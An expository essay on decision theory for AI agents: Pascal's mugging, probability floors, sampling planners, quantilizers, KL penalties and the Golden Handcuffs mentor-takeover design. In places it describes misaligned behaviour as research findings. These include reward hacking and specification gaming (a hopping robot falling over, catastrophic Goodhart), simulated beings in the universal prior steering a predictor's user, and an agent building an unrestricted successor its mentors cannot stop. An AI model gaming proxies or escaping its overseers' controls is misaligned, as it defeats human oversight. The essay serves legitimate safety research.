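Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and otherwise threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, using magic powers from outside our world, which would have to be a simulation. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

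Most people would keep their money. An agent that weights hypotheses by program length and cares about each life equally would have trouble doing so, because an enormous number can have a very short description. Suppose the story about magic powers takes 10,000 bits to specify. Its weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹⁰. The expected number of deaths, 3↑↑↑↑3 divided by 10³⁰¹⁰, is for practical purposes still 3↑↑↑↑3.

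The stranger could also kill people because the agent paid, but Yudkowsky points out that with finite stakes, these opposite possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Cancellation is fairly easy to argue for in Pascal's original wager, where a small chance of infinite happiness is meant to justify belief in God, because rival gods could offer infinite rewards too. Commenters on the post still raised the objection, and one answer was that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs everything else the agent cares about, including the fate of the Earth.

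Yudkowsky did not claim to have a solution, but considered making hypotheses less probable if they need a lot of time or memory to compute: "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" Such a penalty could also change the agent's other beliefs. Simulating real quantum physics takes far more computation than coarsely simulating one human mind, and simulating galaxies takes more than simulating tiny lights on a painted backdrop. An agent that treats computationally demanding hypotheses as improbable would refuse the mugger, but it might also come to believe that galaxies are only lights on a backdrop.

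### Expected utilities that do not converge

The trouble doesn't require a mugger, as de Blanc (2007) showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. The agent in this proof can feed a number into an unknown function and gets a number back. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, all with positive probability, and its utility depends on the number it gets back. The expected utility of trying a new input *k* is a sum over all hypotheses *f*:

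$$\sum_f p(f)\, U(f(k))$$

If the utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms of this sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge. To prove this, de Blanc lists all programs in order and defines B(*j*) as the largest number that any of the first *j* programs returns for *k*. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each *j*, there is a hypothesis that agrees with all past results and then returns something whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(*j*). The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink as *j* grows but stay above a computable lower bound, so the utility is large enough infinitely often to make up for the small probability.

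de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If the agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and a program can find ever higher and ever lower utilities, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An agent that chooses policies by their expected utility then has no basis for choosing at all. AIXI in its usual form escapes this because its rewards lie in a fixed range and a horizon or discount factor keeps their sum finite. An agent that counts lives, with no upper limit, does not escape it.

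De Blanc lists several possible ways to avoid divergent expected utility. The agent could have a bounded utility function, consider fewer hypotheses, care about something other than its perceptions, or have a utility function that no program can compute. A bound may be the simplest, since it guarantees that expected utility converges.

### A bound, a floor and a charge for running time

A bound on utility does not automatically defeat the mugger. If an agent can lose at most *B* units, averting a threat with probability *p* is worth at most *pB*. An agent that assigns the threat a probability of one in a trillion will keep its five units if *B* is below five trillion. If *B* is a quadrillion, it may hand them over.

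A bound also has a drawback, which *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) illustrates with a story. On your deathbed you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of an extremely long life, and otherwise you die at once.

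Beckstead and Thomas call a theory of value reckless if, for any sure gain, it prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough gain. Recklessness is also commonly called fanaticism, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines in almost the same way. They call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses a slightly less probable payoff no matter how much larger that payoff is. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must give up transitivity, which requires that an option better than a second one also be better than anything the second one beats. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Robert Aumann preferred bounded utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument that an agent with unbounded utility would give up a long and happy life for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently good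 prize.

Timid agents also behave oddly in that their best action can depend on events in remote regions of space and time that they cannot influence, because those events may determine how close the total value already is to its limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent that is unsure which theory of value is correct, and handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, must be reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory. A designer who relies on a bound would therefore have to make sure that the agent has no doubts about it.

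A probability floor doesn't change the agent's values, and it makes the sum in de Blanc's proof finite. With a floor of one in 1,000, for example, the sum includes at most 1,000 hypotheses. But the floor doesn't make the agent cautious. With that same floor, the agent on its deathbed accepts the first 6,904 exchanges, which leave it with a 99.9 percent chance of dying immediately. It refuses the next one because that would take its chance of survival below the floor. A mugger whose story has a probability just above the floor can still demand almost anything.

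A penalty on running time changes the agent's beliefs instead. A common version divides a program's weight by its number of steps *t*, which gives 2⁻ˡ/*t* for a program of *l* bits. If simulating and killing *N* people takes at least *N* steps, a program that does so has a weight of at most 2⁻ˡ/*N* and contributes at most 2⁻ˡ expected deaths. All programs together contribute at most one expected death.

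Penalizing hypotheses for running time works only if greater harm takes proportionally more computation. Suppose the agent's utility is a number on a screen. A program can write 2ᵏ in binary in about *k* steps, and its length grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Its weight therefore falls roughly as 1/*k*³, while the utility doubles with every extra digit, so the expected utility sum still diverges. The penalty could protect an agent that cares about simulated people but not one that cares about its reward counter.

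### Objections to a probability floor

According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the floor in 1714 to solve the St Petersburg paradox. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so an agent that maximises expected winnings would pay any finite price to play. Monton (2019) revived Bernoulli's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that in cases like this game and Pascal's mugging, agents that maximise expected utility will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

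The floor's effect depends on how the agent divides up the possible outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some large *N*. With *N* = 9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely outcomes. The player loses a dollar in just one of them, and the average prize is $4,998.50. But every outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, so an agent with a floor of one in 1,000 ignores them all and sees no reason to play.

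The agent could avoid this by grouping the outcomes, for example into "a loss" and "a gain", but then its decisions would depend on the grouping. This matters in practice when designers give an agent a more detailed model of the world. A disaster that used to be one outcome with a probability of 2 percent might become a hundred variants at 0.02 percent each, all below the floor.

A better rule ranks outcomes from worst to best and removes only the extremes, up to a total probability equal to the floor at each end. In Pruss's game, this removes the ten worst and ten best outcomes and leaves the average unchanged. The rule still removes the mugger's threat, which is at the very bottom of the ranking, but it also removes any real catastrophe of similarly low probability, which would be there too.

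Small risks also add up. In response to an earlier defence of floors by Nicholas Smith, Yoaav Isaacs objected that an agent neglecting small probabilities can end up taking arbitrarily high risks for very little reward. Suppose that each use of a machine saves the agent one unit of effort and has a one in 2,000 chance of causing an explosion. With a floor of one in 1,000, the agent ignores the danger every time. If an explosion would not stop the agent from acting, the probability of at least one explosion over 10,000 uses is 99.3 percent.

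Defenders of the floor can reply that the agent should assess its whole course of action instead of each use separately. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly treats wearing a seat belt as reducing one's overall risk, although the risk on any single trip is tiny. This reply solves the problem with the machine, but somebody has to decide which occasions to group together. If the agent expects to meet enough muggers in its life, the chance that at least one is telling the truth may also rise above the floor. And if a company runs a million copies of an agent, a harm that has a negligible chance of occurring in each copy's lifetime may be almost certain to occur in at least one of them.

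A trader can exploit a floor as well. Suppose the floor is 1 percent, and the agent holds a ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the second stage of a draw and then a 1 in 10 chance of winning a million units. The overall chance of winning is 1 in 200, so the agent considers the ticket worthless. The trader offers to swap it for a ticket that pays 100 units to anyone who reaches the second stage, which the agent values at 5 units, and charges 1 unit for the swap. If the agent fails to reach the second stage, it is 1 unit poorer than if it had never traded. If it succeeds, the original ticket now has a 1 in 10 chance of winning, well above the floor, and is worth 100,000 units to the agent. The agent pays another unit to swap back, and so holds the ticket it started with but is 2 units poorer.

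This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they are certain to leave it worse off. An agent that predicts its second trade will refuse the first, and one that commits to a plan will refuse the second. The floor alone provides neither remedy. The case also resembles a moving horizon, because the agent's preferences change as the draw proceeds. Before the draw, it prefers to keep the second ticket to the end, so it has a reason to prevent its later self from trading back.

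Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent that has excluded a possibility will not bet on it. An agent that has excluded fires, for example, sees no value in a fire extinguisher, even a free one. If two actions differ only by an additional tiny risk of disaster, the agent is indifferent between them. Designers could fix that last problem by letting the agent use the ignored probabilities to break ties.

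Some defenders of the floor, including Rethink Priorities in *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, argue that evidence often cannot settle exactly how small a very small probability is. This argument is more persuasive for practical agents than for ideal ones, whose probabilities follow exactly from the lengths of programs. But it does not justify treating muggers differently from disasters that have never happened, because evidence about the exact probability of such disasters is just as scarce.

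### Rare outcomes in a sampled estimate

Planners such as MC-AIXI estimate probabilities from a limited number of simulated futures, called rollouts, so they can miss improbable outcomes even without an explicit probability floor. Suppose a planner runs 10,000 rollouts of a plan that has a one in a million chance of leading to some outcome. The probability that the outcome appears in at least one rollout is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. When it does appear, it usually appears only once, and the planner estimates its probability at one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high.

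| Rollouts per plan | Chance that the outcome appears | Estimated probability if it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 times too high |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 times too high |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | on average 1.6 times too high |
| 100,000,000 | almost 100% | typically within 10% |

Suppose a mugger demands 5 units, threatens a loss of a million units, and has a one in a million chance of carrying out the threat. The expected loss is 1 unit, so an agent that calculates exactly refuses. An agent that samples 10,000 rollouts also refuses in about 99 percent of its decisions, because none of the rollouts include the loss. In the other 1 percent, at least one rollout does, so the agent estimates an expected loss of at least 100 units and pays. Its estimates are correct on average, so sampling doesn't remove the threat as a probability floor would. If the mugger comes back 100 times, the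 agent has about a 63 percent chance of paying at least once.

The sampling agent overlooks real disasters equally often. If the same one in a million chance concerned a loss of 100 million units, an exact calculation would put the expected loss at 100 units, so giving up 5 units to prevent it would be well worthwhile. The sampling agent would fail to prevent it in 99 percent of its decisions.

Increasing the number of rollouts makes the agent more accurate about moderate stakes but also more vulnerable to vast ones, as the ideal agent is. With a million rollouts, it will hardly ever overestimate the modest threat enough to pay. But if a mugger threatens a loss of a trillion units with the same probability, the agent notices the threat in 63 percent of its decisions, instead of 1 percent, and pays.

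In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related limit for humans and AI systems trying to agree on how good different states of the world are. The participants can evaluate individual states and sample one another's beliefs, and they use these samples to decide what messages to send. For any procedure of the type Nayebi considers, there is a case where two participants' beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, as they might over one rare state, yet they need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, the number of samples grows exponentially. For example, if ν is e⁻²⁰ for 20 states, 1/ν is about 485 million.

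Nayebi concludes that finite sampling systematically neglects rare states with high losses, making reward hacking "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem establishes only that very hard cases exist, not that every system will meet or exploit one. Even so, a planner using ordinary sampling needs about three million rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million outcome at least once.

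Nayebi proposes sampling most heavily where errors would be most serious, for example by deliberately searching for failures. This could also help a planner distinguish disasters from muggers, because designers could make it simulate every kind of fire or leak they can think of without doing the same for strangers who claim to have magic powers. The planner would still be just as likely to miss disasters that nobody has thought of.

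### Simulated agents in the universal prior

Ignoring some hypotheses may also protect an agent from hypotheses that contain agents of their own. Paul Christiano proposed this argument in 2016, and Mark Xu explained it in more detail in 2020. It concerns the universal prior, which AIXI uses to weight programs by their length.

Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws. If one of these universes runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve and gain control of much of it. They might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important predictions, and that their own universe, combined with a rule for reading some part of it as output, is one of the hypotheses in that prior. They could then take control of a place that a simple rule would pick out and fill it with the same data that the distant predictor has received so far. Their hypothesis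 would have predicted everything correctly, so it would keep its weight. When a great deal depends on the next prediction, they could write something that makes the predictor's user act in their favour.

Whether this would work depends on the length of the programs. An honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and the location of the agent's sensors in it, while the hostile one has to specify the laws of another universe and the location of the output. Christiano and Xu argue that the hostile program could be shorter because the simulated beings decide which predictor to imitate, and would choose one whose decisions matter, whereas an honest program has to single out one set of sensors among everything in our universe. A difference of even ten bits would give the shorter program almost all of the two hypotheses' combined weight.

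The universal prior's best-known guarantee is of limited help here. Leike notes that it makes at most as many errors in predicting a deterministic sequence as there are bits in the shortest program for that sequence. This limits the number of errors but not when they occur, and a single error might be enough for a hostile hypothesis to do harm.

MC-AIXI cannot represent such a hypothesis. Its prediction trees look up the most recent bits of its history and return a probability, so they cannot run a simulation that continues from one step to the next. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of sequential operations for each prediction, far too few to simulate the evolution of life. That limit becomes much weaker if the network can write down intermediate results and read them back. A restricted predictor might also learn to pursue its own goal without simulating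 any universe, and the restriction offers no obvious protection against that.

Speed priors, which give less weight to programs that run for a long time, make the hostile hypothesis less probable without excluding it. With weights of 2⁻ˡ/*t*, every doubling of the running time costs as much as one additional bit of length. A simulation that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses the equivalent of 332 bits. But an honest hypothesis that simulates our universe from its beginning pays a similar price, so the prior favours quick approximations over both. Whether the agent is then safe depends on what those approximations are. (BoMAI's penalty on memory likewise favours hypotheses that model less of the outside world.)

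The argument has several weak points even for the full universal prior. The simulated beings would have to guess which universal machine defines the prior, since this determines which programs are short. They would also have to compute our data exactly, which would require a universe with enormous resources, and they would need some reason to care about a universe they can never visit. Groups with different aims might compete to influence the same predictor, though this would not stop them from distorting its predictions. Nobody has calculated the lengths of the competing programs, so it is unknown how likely an ideal agent is to fail in this way.

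### The Gödel prior

Limiting computation can also stop an agent from working at all. AIXItl, Hutter's bounded variant of AIXI, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Before it acts, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length *n* in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It keeps a program only if one of these proofs shows that the program never overestimates the reward its own policy will earn. At every step, AIXItl runs the programs it has kept and follows the one with the highest estimate.

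Leike found a universal machine for which no program passes this check, and calls the hypothesis weighting based on it the Gödel prior. At step *k*, the machine first spends *k* steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a promised value of 2, although no policy can be worth more than 1. As long as arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that a program never overstates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore has no program to follow.

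The failure comes from AIXItl's reliance on proofs, because AIXI needs none and would act normally with the same machine. Relaxing the limits *t*, *l* and *n* doesn't help, because the list of programs stays empty whatever their values. An agent that never acts won't disable its off switch, but it won't do anything useful either, so this hardly counts as an accidental safeguard. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and prefers to limit the computing time of a procedure that converges on AIXI without proofs.

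### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a variant of AIXI whose safety depends on taking improbable hypotheses seriously. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number that the designers choose. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from doing anything new.

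One or more trusted mentors, human or AI, can act in the agent's place. The agent measures value so that a constant reward of 1 forever is worth 1, and a constant reward of −*L* is worth −*L*. Whenever the value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, so the agent can learn from them without exploring on its own.

Suppose the agent could open a valve that nobody has opened before. Some of its hypotheses are programs that behave normally until the valve first opens and then give a reward of −*L* forever. Like the hostile hypotheses in the universal prior, they have predicted all the past data perfectly, so experience has not counted against them. If *p* is the probability that the agent assigns to this permanent punishment, the value of its best plan after opening the valve is at most

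$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

This is −1 or less once *p* reaches 2/(*L*+1). With *L* = 1,999,999, a probability of one in a million is enough. The agent would then never choose on its own to open the valve, because a mentor takes control if every available action looks this bad.

When an event is simpler to describe, the programs that attach a punishment to it are shorter and so have more weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never triggers an event before a mentor has done so, provided that *L* is at least 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each additional bit of K therefore doubles the *L* required. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an *L* of more than 10³⁰, even if C is zero.

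They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, but it needs a lot of help from mentors until then. In the schedule they analyse, a random takeover begins at step *t* with probability *t*^(−1/3) and lasts ln *t*/(6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps, takeovers last about 230 steps and the agent acts for about 100 steps between them, so mentors are still in control 70 percent of the time. After a billion steps, they are in control about a quarter of the time.

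Like AIXI, the agent is not computable, so nobody can run it. It also treats beneficial and dangerous novelty alike, so it may never surpass its mentors where that would require an unprecedented kind of action. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor may then be unable to stop.

Fear of an extreme punishment can also enforce a bad policy. Leike proved that the threat of zero reward forever can keep AIXI to a fixed policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that experience does not correct this fear because the threatening world looks exactly like an ordinary one as long as the agent follows the policy. The Golden Handcuffs agent has similar fears, but its mentors can show it that an action is harmless by taking it first, so the design is only as safe as the mentors.

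The agent would probably deal with Pascal's mugger by asking a mentor for help. A first encounter with a mugger is a simple event that has never happened before, so if *L* is large enough, the expected value falls below −1 and the mentor decides whether to pay.

A probability floor would probably remove much of this protection. This is an inference from Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof, which is for an agent without a floor. Suppose *L* is 1,999,999 and the agent gives the punishment for opening the valve a probability of one in a million. By the proof, an agent without a floor must leave the valve closed, but one that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 may open it. Raising *L* would not help, because the agent with the floor ignores the punishment however severe it is. It would still avoid events whose punishment it considers more probable than one in 100,000. But if the floor applied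 to each hypothesis separately, it might not avoid even these, since the probability of punishment can come from many programs that are each improbable.

Penalising hypotheses for long running times might do less damage. Ebtekar and Cohen note that earlier work by Cohen and Hutter adjusted a similar agent's hypotheses to guard against events that a program can recognise quickly. Sampling would be worse, because with 10,000 rollouts and a one in a million chance of punishment, the agent would see the danger and call a mentor in only about 1 percent of its decisions. In the rest, it could open the valve.

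## Theory of weak and random search

A practical agent that examines only some of its options will often miss the one with the highest score. If the scores contain errors, this can be an advantage, because an option can score highest by being overrated rather than by being good.

### Why the highest score misleads

Suppose 100 actions are all worth exactly 0, and an agent's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, or about 4.9 with a million actions. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen action tends to be too high, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves more generally that if a score never falls when one of its error terms rises, the error terms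 of the highest-scoring option tend to be larger than usual.

The curse alone makes the agent too optimistic, but a harder search does no harm. Suppose the true values also vary, independently of the errors and with the same bell-shaped distribution. On average, half of the winning score is then true value and half is error. The best-looking of 100 actions scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8, and the best-looking of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, so the agent still gains by searching harder.

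Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, whose results reflect students' knowledge until the students have a strong enough incentive to cheat. An agent's measured reward may likewise be only a proxy for what its designers want. Pursuing the proxy often improves the true result at first but makes it worse past some point, which a weak search may never reach.

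### One disastrous action in a million

Suppose an agent can choose among a million actions, and the one with the highest score is disastrous. A full maximiser always takes it. A weaker agent draws *n* actions at random and takes the best of them, so it causes the disaster only if it draws that action. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that a rare outcome appears in a planner's rollouts. The last column of the table assumes that the scores of the harmless actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

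| Actions drawn | Chance of taking the disastrous action | Average score of the best harmless action drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | almost 100 |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 improves the harmless result by about one point and makes the disaster 100 times as likely. In this example, a designer who knew about the disastrous action would stop at 100.

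However, the danger adds up over many decisions, as do the small risks that a probability floor ignores. Making 10,000 decisions with 100 draws each is as risky as making one decision with a million draws.

The protection also depends on the search not using earlier scores to choose what to try next. Suppose each action consists of 20 yes-or-no settings, which gives about a million combinations, and the score rises with every setting that matches the disastrous action. An agent that changes one setting at a time and keeps each improvement will find the disastrous action after scoring at most 21 combinations. Gradient-based training, which repeatedly adjusts a system in the direction that raises its score, resembles this procedure more than random draws. The number of options a system examines is therefore a poor guide to how safe its search is.

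### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that is designed to search weakly. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

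The safety guarantee follows from one property. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. If each action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

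The expected cost is thus at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. In the example with a million actions, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and *q* = 0.01 takes the disastrous action with probability one in 10,000.

That is also the risk from taking the best of 100 random draws, which a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends as a simpler method that is almost as good. The best of *n* draws obeys the same kind of bound, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because the agent can take an action only if at least one of the *n* draws produces it. For the same bound, the quantilizer gets slightly more utility, averaging 99.5 instead of 99.0 in the example. Taylor proved that no other method gets more utility than the quantilizer for the same bound.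 An engineer who samples 100 answers and keeps the best to save computation therefore gets nearly the same guarantee by accident, but loses it by sampling more.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) turns the bound into a performance guarantee. If the base distribution has an average hidden cost of *k*, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. A designer can choose the *q* that maximizes this guarantee. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, the guarantee is 100 − 50*q* − *k*/*q*. For *k* = 0.1, it is highest at *q* ≈ 0.045, where it is about 95.5. For *k* = 5, the best *q* is about 0.32, and the guarantee falls to about 68. If all actions had nearly the same score, plain imitation would be best, since departing from it would gain little.

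The bound has several limits:

- It is relative to the base distribution. If humans cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may cause one in every ten.
- It weakens when the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster takes ten unusual steps, each of which a human would take one time in ten. A human would take all ten with a probability of one in ten billion. If each step makes up the top tenth of the options by score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes all ten for certain. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but whole plans are much harder to list and rank.
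- It assumes that hidden effects are only costs. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely human actions, one has a hidden cost of 1,000 and another a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may always pick the costly one. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

A designer might try to combine high scores with human-like behaviour more directly, by having the agent take the action with the best weighted sum of the two. *When to use quantilization* explains that this can fail badly because the agent always settles on one action, which may do huge hidden harm that humans almost never cause because they almost never take that action. A quantilizer prevents this by choosing its action at random.

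Carey also tested quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the score in all three. One that was rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers did better than these learners at the intended tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. In a pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the results are stronger evidence against this way of building them than against the theorem.

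### Stopping an optimisation early

Training can also be weak because it stops before the score reaches its maximum. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why this may help. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

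An optimiser that starts inside the solid first moves in the direction of the proxy reward. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

A simpler case has the same geometry. Suppose an agent has six hours to write a report. Each unit of accuracy takes two hours and each unit of polish takes one. The score is accuracy plus polish, but the reader needs only accuracy. Starting from nothing, the agent increases both equally until it runs out of time with two units of each. It can then raise its score only by trading accuracy for polish, and it ends with six units of polish and no accuracy. This trade raises the score from 4 to 6 but reduces the report's value to the reader from 2 to 0.

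Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimising, given an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the rate it would gain by moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the report example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71 percent. After the turn, the score rises at 32 percent of the original rate, so the agent stops with two units of accuracy. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 17 percent, and the agent would continue until no accuracy was left.

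Karwowski and colleagues tested this in gridworlds and other small environments, with proxies made by blending pairs of random reward functions. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The drops were less severe for short-sighted agents. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle θ would start to fall, even if the true one would keep rising. Designers choose rewards more carefully than by random blending, so the 19.3 percent figure is weak evidence of how often real systems pass the turning point.

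A project that stops training when its budget runs out might stop before the turn by luck. In that case, nobody would have estimated θ, and the next version could go past it with a larger budget.

### Penalising distance from a base policy

Developers of language models often discourage extreme optimisation with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model close to its original behaviour, they subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

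$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability of output *x* under the base model and *P*(*x*) its probability after training. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the base model's outputs get a reward above *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A new policy that gets more than 1,000 on one percent of its outputs raises its average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that gets more than a million on one in 100,000 outputs raises its average by at least as much, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. By making the high rewards larger and rarer, a policy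 can reach any average reward while its divergence shrinks towards zero. If the probability of exceeding *x* were e⁻ˣ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, both policies would have a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues show that when the extreme rewards come from errors and true utility is light-tailed, the policy's average true utility returns to the base model's level as the divergence approaches zero. They call the combination of unlimited reward and no added utility catastrophic Goodhart.

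A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would not allow a policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs when the base model does so once in 10¹⁸. That policy makes these outputs ten trillion times as likely, and the quantilizer can make an output at most 100 times as likely. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is still small, because it averages over all outputs and nearly all of them are as likely as before. But a quantilizer cannot make a bad score informative. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of utility, selecting ever higher scores mostly selects large errors, and average utility falls back to the base model's level.

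Kwa and colleagues prove that the opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility has no upper limit, it then rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. This result requires independence. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and errors follow one with a standard deviation of 2 but affect only options whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The highest scores then nearly always belong to these mediocre options, so selecting for still higher scores almost never finds an excellent one.

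Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate, but using their best example in one percent of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. However, their search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. Other researchers have measured true quality falling as models optimise a learned reward, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on utility. The theorem proves only that bad policies with a low divergence exist. Training may not find these policies, though it is more likely to if it searches well.

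### The five-and-ten problem

Randomness can also protect an agent from mistakes in reasoning about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for a proof of what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the five brings more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

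If it searches for long enough, it takes the five. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes five it gets 5, and if it takes ten it gets 0". The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five.
2. P is then true. The agent does get 5 for taking five, and the part about taking ten is true in logic because its condition is false: the agent doesn't take the ten.
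3. The agent can go through these steps itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement for which a system can prove this is itself provable. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes five dollars.

A shorter search would have prevented the mistake, because an agent that runs out of time before finding the proof takes the ten dollars by default. More thinking does not correct it. AIXI does not face this problem because it is defined as being outside the environment it reasons about.

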